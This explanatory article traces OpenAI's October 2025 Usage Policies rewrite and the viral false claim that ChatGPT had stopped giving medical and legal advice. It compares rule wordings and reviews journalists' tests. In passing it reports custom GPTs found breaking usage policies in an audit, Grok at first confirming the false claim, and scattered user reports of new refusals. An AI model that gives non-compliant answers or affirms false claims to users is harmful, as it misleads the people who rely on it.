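# OpenAI's October 2025 usage-policy rewrite and the false claim that ChatGPT would stop giving medical and legal advice

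## OpenAI's rules on professional advice before October 2025

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, put into effect a rewritten version of its Usage Policies, the published rules on what people and companies may not use its services for. Within days, viral posts claimed that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. OpenAI staff denied this, and ChatGPT continued to answer such questions. In mid-November, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) described the update as more a change of wording than a ban and noted that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request.

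The posts conflated whether OpenAI had changed the text of its rules with whether ChatGPT had changed its answers. OpenAI covers the two in separate documents and can rewrite one without changing the other.

### Usage rules and model behaviour

The Terms of Use are the contract between OpenAI and its users. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), dated March 14, already made the Usage Policies part of that contract, so breaking the policies meant breaking the contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force from January 1, two months after the episode, is an example of how such a contract treats professional advice. Users accept that they should not rely on the output as a substitute for professional advice, and they agree not to use output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, including medical and legal ones. Clauses like these settle who bears the risk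 when an answer is wrong and do not instruct the model.

The Usage Policies state what users have agreed not to do. Most large developers publish similar rules, usually called an "acceptable use policy". Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and distinguished them from what he called model behaviour policies, which govern the conduct of the model rather than of its users. By the spring of 2024, eight of the 30 restricted medical advice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI restricted legal and financial advice as well.

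OpenAI describes how the model itself should behave in a separate document, the Model Spec, which it uses as a target in training. The edition current during the episode, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is dated October 27, two days before the new Usage Policies took effect. Its section "Provide information without giving regulated advice" says that on legal, medical and financial matters, the model should give people information, stop short of the definitive advice that a licensed professional would best give, and add a short disclaimer or suggest seeking qualified help.

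In the section's medical example, a user reports dizziness and loss of vision after standing up too quickly and asks what is wrong. In the answer OpenAI marks as correct, the model explains that the usual cause is orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing. It lists common causes of the drop, such as dehydration and certain medications, suggests getting up slowly, and describes when to see a doctor. The answer OpenAI marks as a violation is the single sentence "You have orthostatic hypotension."

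If OpenAI added a sentence to its Usage Policies restricting tailored medical advice, that alone would not change how ChatGPT answers a question about dizziness. ChatGPT does not look up the policy page before it replies. Its answer depends on its training and on the instructions that OpenAI places in the conversation. To make ChatGPT refuse, OpenAI would have to train the model to do so, instruct it to, or put a filter between the model and the user.

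Developers do sometimes build a use policy into the model itself. Klyman describes training on human feedback and automatic filters as ways to do this. He cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for which the company removed some policy-violating material from the training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. So the Usage Policies can shape model behaviour, but only if OpenAI decides to build in a given rule. On professional advice, its published decision pointed against doing so. Alongside the dizziness question, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks whether to buy a particular company's stock, and it marks as a violation a reply that cites the lack of a licence and offers only generalities.

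The Model Spec is evidence of what OpenAI intended, which is weaker than evidence of what ChatGPT answered on a given day. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the document, which it usually writes up to three months ahead of their behaviour. The guidance on regulated advice was not a last-minute addition, since Zvi Mowshowitz listed the same heading in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, his review of the February 2025 edition.

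A usage rule on advice is useful even though the model has its own guidance, partly because companies building on OpenAI's models can override that guidance. OpenAI gives every instruction in the Model Spec a level of authority, and the section on regulated advice sits at the "developer" level, which these companies can change. A clinic could instruct the model to name a single most likely diagnosis, and the model should then generally comply. The clinic must still follow the Usage Policies. Their licensed-advice rule, which restricts tailored advice of the kind that needs a professional licence, therefore matters most where the model will not refuse.

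OpenAI notes that many breaches of the Usage Policies, such as spam and scams, are hard to prevent through model behaviour because they concern what people do with a text after the model has written it. The company relies instead on monitoring and account penalties, up to termination. Outsiders can see little of this enforcement. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and argued that enforcement is difficult in practice.

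In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested whether 782 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure and share, complied with OpenAI's Usage Policies. They found signs of non-compliance in 58.7% of them. The test was strict, since one bad answer to any of about ten prompts was enough to fail a GPT. The sample covered romantic, cybersecurity and academic GPTs, but no medical or legal ones. Most of the non-compliant behaviour was already present in OpenAI's underlying model before users customised it.

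### The February 2023 rule

OpenAI first wrote its usage rules for software developers. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company's main product was a programming interface (API) that let other firms build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI then set requirements case by case and reviewed applications before their release. It loosened that system in October 2022, and on November 9 it dropped the requirement to register applications and turned to monitoring for violations. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, and the public began to use the models directly.

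On February 15, 2023, OpenAI merged its separate use-case and content policies into a single set for all users. A surviving copy of *Usage policies* (2023) has three lines on professional advice in its list of disallowed uses. The legal and financial lines disallowed tailored advice "without a qualified person reviewing the information", and the legal line also disallowed the unauthorised practice of law. The health line disallowed "telling someone that they have or do not have a certain health condition" and giving instructions on how to cure or treat one.

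In some respects this was stricter than the October 2025 text that caused the alarm. The health line had no exception for a qualified reviewer, whereas the later wording allows tailored advice with appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The part about treatment wasn't limited to tailored advice, so read literally, it would have covered general instructions for treating a sprained ankle. The model answer to the dizziness question, with its tip about standing up slowly, would have been borderline. The list applied to every user of every OpenAI service, including ChatGPT.

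Yet ChatGPT kept discussing symptoms with the public throughout 2023. This showed, more than two years before the viral posts, that a line in the Usage Policies does not determine what the chatbot will answer.

In the same document, OpenAI required consumer-facing products in the medical, financial and legal industries to tell users that they were dealing with AI and to explain its limitations. That requirement makes sense only if OpenAI expected such products to exist. It seems fairest to read the February 2023 rule as an attempt to stop businesses from presenting the model as a doctor or a lawyer, though its wording was broad enough to cover much more.

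### The January 2024 split

OpenAI rewrote the policies on January 10, 2024, the day it opened the GPT Store, its marketplace for custom GPTs. Spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, now that everyday users around the world could build their own GPTs. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* reported his remark while covering another part of the rewrite, the removal of an explicit ban on military uses.

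The new arrangement was the change that mattered for professional advice. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, recorded it for Open Terms Archive, an independent project that saves successive versions of company policies and records the differences. Bai counted three lists of prohibitions. The Universal Policies applied to every user of every service, a second set applied to people who build with OpenAI's tools, and a third governed what could appear in the GPT Store. The rules for builders differed between the API and custom GPTs. The rules beyond the Universal Policies are the service-specific policies.

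OpenAI moved the restriction on tailored advice out of the rules for everyone and into the rules for builders. What a person had to observe now depended on how that person used the technology:

- An ordinary ChatGPT user had only the Universal Policies to follow. They did not mention tailored advice. The nearest thing, which the site WiredWhite reproduces, was an instruction to obey the law, with the example of not engaging in "regulated activity without complying with applicable regulations".
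- A company building on the API could not provide tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the company disclosed the use of AI and its limitations.
- The maker of a custom GPT could not provide such advice at all. The list for custom GPTs contained the same line as the API list, without the exception for professional review.

The outright ban on telling people that they have a health condition was gone. The policy now listed medical advice alongside legal and financial advice, with the same requirement for all three. This relaxed the rules for firms using the API, which could now offer a symptom checker if a physician reviewed its output. Makers of custom GPTs did not have this option, and according to Bai, OpenAI also kept GPTs that perform regulated activities out of the Store. The pages do not give a reason for the difference. One may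 be that a custom GPT answers users directly inside ChatGPT, where its maker has no obvious way to have a professional review the answer first.

Both lists for builders also had a separate rule against automated decisions in areas that affect people's safety, rights or well-being, such as credit, employment and housing. This rule, a forerunner of the high-stakes automation rule, covered decisions a system makes about people rather than the advice it gives them, which fell under the licensed-advice rule.

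This structure lasted until October 2025. OpenAI updated the policies once before then, on January 29, 2025, and the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the update as clarifying what applicable laws prohibit within "our Universal Policies". The lists for builders stayed in place alongside those policies. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues still used the section for custom GPTs, and gave legal and medical advice as examples of what it explicitly prohibited. The duty to respect professional regulation also applied to ordinary users of new products. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) barred users of ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks online on a person's behalf, from using it for regulated activities without following the applicable laws.

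### ChatGPT as a source of health information in 2025

While these rules stood, OpenAI was encouraging people to bring health questions to ChatGPT. In May 2025 it published HealthBench, a test that scores a model's replies in 5,000 realistic health conversations against criteria written by 262 physicians. A model that refuses to answer earns few points, so the test would be of little use to a company that wanted its chatbot to stay silent on medicine. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, a new generation of the model behind ChatGPT, and made health one of its selling points. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* said OpenAI had made clear at the launch that ChatGPT was a place to go with health queries.

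Around August 2025, OpenAI hired Nate Gross, a co-founder of the physicians' network Doximity, to lead its healthcare strategy, and Ashley Alexander, a former co-head of product at Instagram, to lead its healthcare products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). This effort led to ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026. OpenAI had been preparing for about two years, so the work began around the start of 2024, well before the October 2025 policy rewrite.

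That timetable comes from Karan Singhal, who leads health AI at OpenAI and co-wrote HealthBench. A ban on medical answers in October 2025 would have undone the work of Singhal's team. OpenAI had promoted its new model for medical answers less than three months earlier, and it launched a product devoted to them about two months later. OpenAI had no comparable programme for law, so the commercial argument against a ban on legal answers is weaker. Singhal replied publicly to the viral posts on November 3, covering legal as well as health information.

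## What the October 2025 rewrite changed

The new wording was public about four weeks before the viral posts. The data company Databricks hosts a copy of the Usage Policies from October 3, 2025 on its documentation site. That copy already contains the full new text and gives October 29 as the effective date. At the top, OpenAI says it has "recently updated these policies" and links to the previous version.

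OpenAI explained little of what it had changed. In its one-sentence changelog entry, it said the update reflects "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services". The October 3 copy also links to a help page with more detail, but OpenAI has since replaced that page with its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), which covers only the next revision.

Comparing the versions therefore depends on saved copies. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to company policies, first saved the document on May 11, 2026, too late to catch the rewrite. Its log suggests that OpenAI leaves small edits out of its changelog. ConductAtlas detected a changed sentence on June 25, 2026, but OpenAI's changelog has no entry between October 2025 and October 2026. The change may have been trivial, since the previous one affected only the page's language menu.

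A copy of the policy from November 7, 2025, a few days after the panic, has the same rules as the October 3 copy, so OpenAI had not softened the licensed-advice rule in response to the posts. It had removed the update notice and corrected an error in the preamble, where it had promised to hold people accountable for "appropriate use".

### The licensed-advice rule

Before the rewrite, the rule had two forms, one for companies building on the API and one for makers of custom GPTs. OpenAI replaced both with one line that applies to everybody. *Watch your steps* (2025), a paper on hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, reproduces the API form as it stood in May 2025.

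| | API developers, January 2025 | Custom GPT makers, January 2025 | All users, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice covered | "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" | The same | "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" |
| Exception | "review by a qualified professional" | None | "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" |
| Duty to disclose AI use and its limitations | Yes | Not applicable | No |

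The most important change was the rule's place in the policy. The old rule appeared in a subsection for developers and in the rules for custom GPTs, though Lifehacker's coverage of the panic mentioned only the first. Neither version applied to an ordinary person asking ChatGPT a question. From October 29, the rule appeared in a list that begins "you cannot use our services for" and applies to every user. On paper, the rewrite extended the rule to the public, but it also relaxed the rule for makers of custom GPTs, who could now rely on a professional's involvement.

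The change from a "qualified" to a "licensed" professional makes the exception narrower. A law professor who never joined the bar, or a retired physician whose licence has lapsed, is arguably qualified to review advice but is not licensed. The change from "review" to "appropriate involvement" makes the exception broader. Review suggests that a professional looks at the advice before it reaches the person. Involvement could mean designing the system or checking a sample of its answers, and OpenAI did not define what would be appropriate. In *OpenAI Amends Usage Policies To Include Human Review Requirement for Legal Advice*, Yona presented human review as a new guardrail. It was new for ordinary users, but API developers had needed a professional's review for legal advice since February 2023, and OpenAI had just removed the word "review" from this rule.

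The new rule no longer names financial advice, but it still covers such advice wherever giving it requires a licence, because the words "such as" make law and medicine examples. It no longer covers advice that anyone may lawfully give. A household budget for a particular family is tailored financial advice, but in most places nobody needs a licence to draw one up. A personal exercise plan, which fell under the old heading of "medical/health" advice, is a similar case. The new rule can also cover professions that the old one never named, such as structural engineering.

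The duty to disclose was the only old condition that the October text dropped entirely. Developers may still have a legal duty to disclose. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson pointed to California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, which requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages that give patients clinical information.

Other developers had similar rules by then. Baker Donelson compared the new line with revisions that Anthropic had announced in August 2025. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a comparison of five providers, found clauses on professional advice in the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a similar provision in Google's wider API policy.

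### The high-stakes automation rule

OpenAI also moved the rule on automated decisions from the lists for builders to the list for everyone. The API version that *Watch your steps* reproduces barred developers from making "high-stakes automated decisions" in domains affecting a person's safety, rights or well-being. The October version bars "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review".

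The last three words are new. The old rule stated no exception, although one could argue that a decision a human reviews is no longer automated. The new rule makes the exception for human review explicit. A bank that uses a model to score loan applications complies with this rule if a person reviews the decisions.

OpenAI also revised the list of areas. It added law, medicine and national security, and widened "credit" to "financial activities and credit". It narrowed "essential services" to essential government services, which excludes a private water company, for example, unless that counts as critical infrastructure. It moved social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or traits) from the list to a separate prohibition, with no exception for human review. OpenAI explicitly presented the old list as a set of examples, but it doesn't say whether the 13 areas in the new one are exhaustive.

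This rule now covers medicine and law too, so the new text mentions them twice, once for advice and once for decisions. Telling a patient that a mole looks harmless is advice, while automatically refusing that patient a referral is a decision. A provider can restrict one without the other. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* found that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, covered legal and medical decisions in a clause on high-stakes automation but was not among the companies with a specific clause on professional advice.

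### Three cases under both wordings

Under the January 2025 text, a person who described their own rash to ChatGPT and asked what it was broke no rule on advice. The Universal Policies barred users from engaging in regulated activity without following the regulations, and asking about one's own skin is not a regulated activity.

Under the October text, the answer depends on the word "provision". The old rule addressed builders, so the provider was plainly the company or person offering the tool. The new rule forbids "you" to use the services for "provision of tailored advice", without specifying who provides the advice to whom. If the provider has to be the user, the person with the rash hasn't broken the rule, because they aren't giving anyone advice. If ChatGPT can be the provider, they have broken it by using the service to get tailored medical advice with no professional involved.

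The more natural reading is that the user is the one providing the advice. Most of the surrounding items, such as harassment and weapons development, are things that users do, and people normally provide advice to somebody else. The other reading would also make an everyday use of ChatGPT, one that OpenAI was promoting, a breach of OpenAI's own terms. These reasons are not conclusive, because the February 2023 rule, read literally, was also broader than OpenAI seems to have wanted, and OpenAI put the new line in a list for the general public without adding "to others".

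Professional readers differed in emphasis. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice*, took the rule to mean that individuals may not use the products to provide any legal or medical advice. This summary treats the user as the one giving advice, but it omits the word "tailored" and the exception for professionals. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, focused instead on people who consult the chatbot for themselves. She told Bloomberg Government in an interview about the terms that they bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". OpenAI removed the ambiguity in November 2026, when it limited the rule to building or offering AI tools that advise others.

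OpenAI's separate Service Terms do not resolve the case of the rash either. According to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, OpenAI states there that it does not intend people to use its services to diagnose or treat health conditions. That statement describes the product's intended use, and a person can use a product in unintended ways without breaching a prohibition.

A clinic whose app advises patients is an easier case, because the rule applied to the clinic both before and after October. Suppose the clinic built the app on the API. The January text required a qualified professional to review the advice, and the clinic had to tell patients about the AI and its limitations. The October text requires the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional. It might now be enough for a physician to write the app's instructions and audit a share of its replies each week, which would have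 been hard to reconcile with the January review requirement. The Usage Policies no longer require the clinic to notify patients, but in California it would still have to consider the state's disclosure law.

If the clinic had made a custom GPT instead, the January text would have banned the tailored advice, whereas the October text allows it on the same terms as the app. If either tool starts making decisions, such as refusing requests for repeat prescriptions, the high-stakes automation rule also applies, and a person must review those decisions.

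The rewrite most clearly changed the case of someone who uses ChatGPT to advise a friend. Suppose the friend has received an eviction notice, and the user pastes it into ChatGPT and passes on a recommendation about how to respond. Before the rewrite, only the clause on regulated activity could apply, and whether it did depended on how much legal help local law allowed an unlicensed person to give.

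After the rewrite, "provision" describes this user's conduct well, because the recommendation is tailored, it goes to another person, and no lawyer is involved. The meaning of "that requires a license" remains uncertain. If it refers to the kind of advice that lawyers and doctors need a licence to give, the user has broken the rule. If it refers to the particular act, the user has broken the rule only where the law requires a licence for helping a friend in this way. The examples that follow, "such as legal or medical advice", weakly support the first reading.

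### Were the rules "still the same"?

The Verge, a technology news site, corrected the viral claim in early November and said the rules "are still the same". That would have been a fair description of ChatGPT's answers. It describes the policy text most accurately for companies using the API, which had faced a restriction on tailored advice since 2023 and still faced one, with somewhat different conditions.

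The Verge's statement is wrong for makers of custom GPTs, because OpenAI gave them an exception they did not have before. For ordinary ChatGPT users, whether it is right depends on how one reads the new line. If the rule covers only advice that legally requires a licence in the situation at hand, it adds little to the old instruction to respect regulations. If it covers all tailored legal or medical advice, OpenAI added a restriction that these users did not face under the January text. The Verge assumes the narrow reading without arguing for it.

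Karan Singhal's remark that this was not a new change to the terms has the same problem, although the text had been public for a month by then. People who noticed that the wording had changed were right about that.

### Changes that the panic hid

OpenAI also extended its restriction on political campaigning and lobbying from developers to the public, as it did with the licensed-advice rule. The API rules in *Watch your steps* barred developers from "engaging in political campaigning or lobbying". OpenAI enforced its policies in this area at least once, in January 2024, when it suspended the developer of a bot for the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) cites the case as an example of a provider enforcing its usage policies. The October text bars everyone from using the services for campaigning and lobbying, so a volunteer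 who asks ChatGPT to draft a leaflet for a town council candidate now falls within the wording of the rule.

The earlier policy barred developers from facilitating "real money gambling or payday lending". OpenAI also moved real money gambling to the universal list but left payday lending out, so payday lenders are now subject mainly to the general rules on fraud and automated credit decisions.

The rewrite gave developers somewhat more freedom to use biometrics. The January API rules barred "using biometric systems for identification or assessment, including facial recognition", with no exception for consent. OpenAI replaced this with narrower bans on facial recognition databases built without people's consent, real-time remote identification in public spaces, and the classification of individuals by their biometric data. An office door system that identifies employees with their consent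 would have been a problem under the January wording but appears to be acceptable under the new one.

Several of these prohibitions are similar, but not identical, to those in the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* says the Act bans real-time identification by law enforcement, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing persons. The ban in the Usage Policies applies to every user and has no exceptions.

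The rewrite also required users to get OpenAI's "review and approval" before using its services for national security or intelligence purposes. This partly reversed the loosening of January 2024, when OpenAI removed its ban on military and warfare uses but kept a narrower one on harming people and developing weapons. Palazzolo noted at the time, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, that the narrower rule still left the armed forces many uses, such as having a model help analysts interpret data or write software. From October 29, 2025, an analyst doing that work for an intelligence agency needed OpenAI's permission. The API rules of early 2025 mentioned law enforcement and migration, but only as areas where developers could not automate high-stakes decisions.

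Another line bars "unsolicited safety testing". The policy separately bans circumventing OpenAI's safeguards, so this line presumably covers tests that don't circumvent them. The API rules had restricted deception, surveillance and risky applications, but not testing itself. Taken literally, the new line would bar outside researchers from repeating Rodriguez and colleagues' audit of custom GPTs without an invitation from OpenAI. For people who test chatbot safety, this may matter more than the line on medical advice. OpenAI did not define "unsolicited" or mention an exemption for academic research.

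OpenAI expanded its rules on protecting children. The older Universal Policies, in the copy on WiredWhite's site, gave "the exploitation or harm of children" as one example of illegal activity. The October text has a section on minors that lists eight prohibited uses, including grooming, dangerous challenges and the promotion of unhealthy dieting. OpenAI also added disordered eating to the rule on suicide and self-harm, which applies to users of any age.

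## How the false claim spread and was corrected

On Saturday, November 1, 2025, three days after the new rules took effect, the Belarusian news channel NEXTA, which is based in Poland, claimed on X that ChatGPT had stopped giving advice. NEXTA wrote that the chatbot was now officially an "educational tool" and not a consultant, and that "the new terms spell that out clearly". According to the post, ChatGPT would no longer name medications or give dosages, supply lawsuit templates or court strategies, or offer investment tips. The news site NE Herald reproduced much of the post.

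None of these details is in the Usage Policies, which do not mention medications, dosages, templates or investment tips, or use the phrase "educational tool". NEXTA was right about the date and about OpenAI restricting some legal and medical advice. But it listed things the model would refuse to do, whereas the licensed-advice rule covers what people may use the model for. NEXTA may have compiled the list by imagining what a chatbot would have to refuse if it could not give tailored advice.

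Whoever wrote the post had probably seen the policy page. Kanchwala (2025), in *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions*, reports that NEXTA also warned about housing, education, migration and employment decisions made without human oversight. Those areas appear in the new policy's rule on high-stakes automation. NEXTA seems to have combined the two rules.

It is unclear whether NEXTA was the first to make the claim. In an undated article, the writer Salis credits an X user called Raven Morgoth with breaking the news and says NEXTA later confirmed it. Salis gives no date for Morgoth's post and no evidence that NEXTA had read it.

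### From NEXTA to Kalshi

Other outlets took the story from NEXTA and from one another. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice* embedded NEXTA's post and presented its list as OpenAI's "new rules". Most of the article was general advice on when not to trust a chatbot, such as when a carbon monoxide alarm goes off. Digital Pakistan credited "NEXTA via News18", an Indian broadcaster, and falsely added that OpenAI had announced the change.

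On Monday, November 3, the betting platform Kalshi posted on X: "JUST IN: ChatGPT will no longer provide health or legal advice." Unlike NEXTA's post, Kalshi's did not mention new terms. Kalshi later deleted its post.

According to Black Dot Research's *Will ChatGPT stop providing health or legal advice?* (2025), a fact-check from Singapore, one viral X post had over 2.4 million views and was also circulating in local chat groups. Black Dot Research does not name the account, but the post was probably Kalshi's. The fact-check summarises the claim as being about "health or legal advice", which is Kalshi's phrase, while NEXTA had written "medical, legal or financial advice".

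Some people began checking the claim the same day. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reported that the search consultant David McSweeney had traced the coverage to NEXTA, whose report he said "kept getting parroted by" other outlets. He also found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, at first confirmed the false claim and changed its answer only when he explained the detail. Anyone who checked the story with Grok that day could have become more convinced of it. Another search specialist, Pedro Dias, deleted his post about it and said he had relied on "a dubious news outlet".

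### What OpenAI denied

Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied to Kalshi's post on November 3. The reply, which Tom's Guide reproduces in full, begins "Not true." Singhal then wrote that "this is not a new change to our terms" and, about ChatGPT's answers, that "Model behavior remains unchanged."

Kalshi had made a claim only about ChatGPT's behaviour, which the second denial answered. The first denial, about the policy, was harder to defend because the wording had changed. A sceptical reader who compared the old and new policies might then have doubted the assurance about behaviour as well.

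OpenAI later repeated the denial about the terms in a statement to CTV News, a Canadian broadcaster. As CTV quoted it, the statement left out the sentence on model behaviour but kept a softer version of the point, that ChatGPT would continue to be "a great resource to help people understand legal and health information". An unnamed spokesperson told Business Insider nearly the same thing. Singhal seems to be the only OpenAI employee who responded to the claim under their own name, and the only one who explicitly denied that the model had changed.

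### What ChatGPT answered after October 29

Several journalists tested the claim by asking ChatGPT for advice. Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT’s usage policy to preclude legal advice* describes three requests made on November 3. When the site asked for a contract to buy a car, ChatGPT offered a formal purchase agreement with warranties and indemnities. When asked whether an employee could claim for negligence if their boss dropped hot water on their foot, it explained what the employee would have to prove, suggested what evidence to gather, and supplied case law on employers' duties and on burns. For a divorce, it offered to write the letters and draft a proposed financial settlement. The site did not report checking whether the cases were real, so its test is evidence that ChatGPT would give legal help, but not that the help was good.

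Black Dot Research's trials, published on November 6, are more relevant to NEXTA's list. The researchers described headache symptoms and asked for a diagnosis and treatment. ChatGPT gave possible explanations, named common painkillers and recommended doses. They then asked for the documents needed to file a lawsuit in Singapore. ChatGPT drafted templates for a statement of claim and a writ of summons, but warned against filing them unchanged. It also advised on which level of court should hear the case. When the researchers thanked it for its "medical advice", it replied that it could give general information but not a diagnosis.

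That reply fits the Model Spec's guidance on regulated advice, which is older than the rewrite, so a disclaimer in November is not a sign of a new restriction.

Ground News' *Don't worry, ChatGPT can still answer your health questions*, a summary of the coverage, mentions another test, apparently Business Insider's. ChatGPT suggested general remedies for a head cold and urged the tester to call 911 for facial immobility. Ground News treats these answers as a sign that ChatGPT cannot give in-depth personal advice. The 911 answer is weak evidence for that, since sudden facial paralysis can be a symptom of a stroke and a doctor on the phone would probably say the same.

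Black Dot Research obtained doses and lawsuit templates from ChatGPT, which disproved NEXTA's claim that both were no longer available. None of the trials covered investment tips.

Showing that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed at all is much harder. ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, and its answers also depend on the wording and on what it has stored about the user. None of the testers reported putting the same questions to it before October 29. If ChatGPT had refused 2% of medical questions before that date and 10% afterwards, someone who asked it four questions in November would still have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no refusal. To detect that increase reliably, a tester would need to ask well over a hundred questions before the date and as many after it.

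OpenAI's record of model releases is also consistent with Singhal's denial. Devicebase's *updating GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1* (2025) reproduces a November 12 release note announcing that OpenAI was replacing GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The false claim therefore spread between the releases of the two models. This is only modest support for the denial, because OpenAI can adjust a model without renaming it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports such a change on October 3, when the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in mental or emotional distress and to guide them towards help offline.

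PPC Land found that some Reddit users said ChatGPT had declined financial or legal questions, while others reported normal answers to similar ones. A more specific report, from November 5, appears on Frontpage, a site that mirrors the programmers' forum Hacker News. A user with a broken bone wrote that they had been consulting ChatGPT for a week alongside a doctor, and that it had objected for the first time the night before, saying "While I can’t give a medical opinion or formally interpret it".

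This report deserves some weight, because the user could compare the answer with a week of earlier conversations. But the quotation stops mid-sentence, and an answer that begins with "While I can't" usually goes on to offer something. The user was also posting under a news story about a ban, and people who have just read such a story are more likely to notice and report a disclaimer. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so on any given day some would have met their first refusal even if nothing had changed.

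The October 3 update could also explain some of the reports, if the conversations touched on distress. It is a poor explanation for the report about a broken bone, because that user noticed nothing unusual until a month after the update. Another user in the same thread had asked ChatGPT for both medical and legal advice while the rumour was spreading, and said the claim was untrue.

The evidence rules out the ban that NEXTA and Kalshi described and makes a large change unlikely. Tests like these would not have detected a small shift towards caution, so the public had only Singhal's word that there wasn't one.

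### Why careful readers were misled

TechRound, a British business site, blamed the episode on publications that copy one another's headlines. That explains much of the early coverage, but some people read the policy itself and still misunderstood it.

The clearest case is CTV News, which published its story on the morning of November 5, two days after Singhal's denial. A forum post by usonian (2025) in *OpenAI ends legal and medical advice on ChatGPT* preserves the story's original opening. The journalist, Elianna Lev, quoted the October rule correctly and compared it with the January text, which few others had done at that point. Yet Lev wrote in the first sentence that OpenAI was changing its policies so that ChatGPT "won’t dole out medical or legal advice to users".

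Lev inferred what the chatbot would do from a rule about what users may do. This inference is easy to make because customers who are told they cannot use a service for something usually expect the service not to offer it. Other readers quoted the line word for word and linked to it, but still presented it as a rule that forbade ChatGPT to give advice. They took the scattered reports of refusals as confirmation.

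Two professional publications also ran misleading headlines. Kang's story for the legal news service Law360 appeared on the evening of November 3 under the headline "OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice". The opening line made clear that the rule applied to users, but the headline did not, and readers without a subscription could see little more than those two lines. Legal IT Insider kept a headline about precluding legal advice even though its article showed ChatGPT giving plenty of legal advice.

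The rule change mattered to lawyers and regulators even if ChatGPT's behavior stayed the same. The health-law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman titled its post *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*, which is defensible as a description of the policy's text. CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, went further. It described OpenAI itself as restricted in its headline, *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing*, and its summary placed diagnosis and drafting legal documents outside "the system’s permitted scope". Some lawyers also had reason to welcome the claim, and Bloomberg Government reported that a number of them had "prematurely and inaccurately celebrated" a ban.

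One participant in the Hacker News discussion asked whether this was "an actual technical change" or only legal self-protection. Another supposed that ChatGPT still gave the information and that OpenAI had merely listed such advice as a disallowed use. Many others believed the headline and wrote about losing a tool they had relied on, including a doctor who used ChatGPT to catch up on rare diseases and hoped to continue.

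### How the corrections fared

CTV rewrote its story to open with OpenAI denying that it had changed its terms, but the page kept its original web address, which contains the words "chatgpt wont provide medical or legal advice". The first version had already spread by then. The Hacker News thread and usonian's post both linked to that address under the title "OpenAI ends legal and medical advice on ChatGPT", and the thread drew 84 comments in about two hours. According to CTV's revised headline, as quoted by randycupertino in *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT Cannot Provide Tailored Legal or Medical Advice*, users could not use the service for tailored advice. That is close to the wording of the rule, though a hurried reader could still take it for a ban.

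The Post Millennial's *ChatGPT can no longer give health, legal advice* states the false claim in its headline and first sentence as something OpenAI had announced. Two paragraphs later, it reports that a spokesperson said the chatbot would still answer health questions.

The fact-checkers disagreed. Black Dot Research had better evidence than Fact Crescendo but a more confusing verdict. It rated the claim "somewhat true" because OpenAI had ruled out advice in the narrow sense of professional, tailored recommendations, even though ChatGPT had produced doses and court documents in Black Dot's own trials. Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* rated the claim "misleading" but repeated much of NEXTA's list, including that ChatGPT cannot recommend specific medications or dosages. It also said ChatGPT would reject a question about taking ibuprofen for a rash, and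 it attributed to OpenAI's usage page a sentence banning medical, legal and financial advice outright, which the October text does not contain.

Three other corrections were right that ChatGPT would still answer medical and legal questions, which mattered most to the public, but they understated how much the policy's text had changed. PPC Land reported that an archived policy from March 2025 contained identical restrictions, although OpenAI had since changed both the wording of the rule and whom it covered. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* stated that the line about advice that "requires a license" was already in earlier versions, then said in the next sentence that the older policies lacked the reference to licensing. Roth's *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice*, in The Verge, quoted both versions, so readers could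 compare them.

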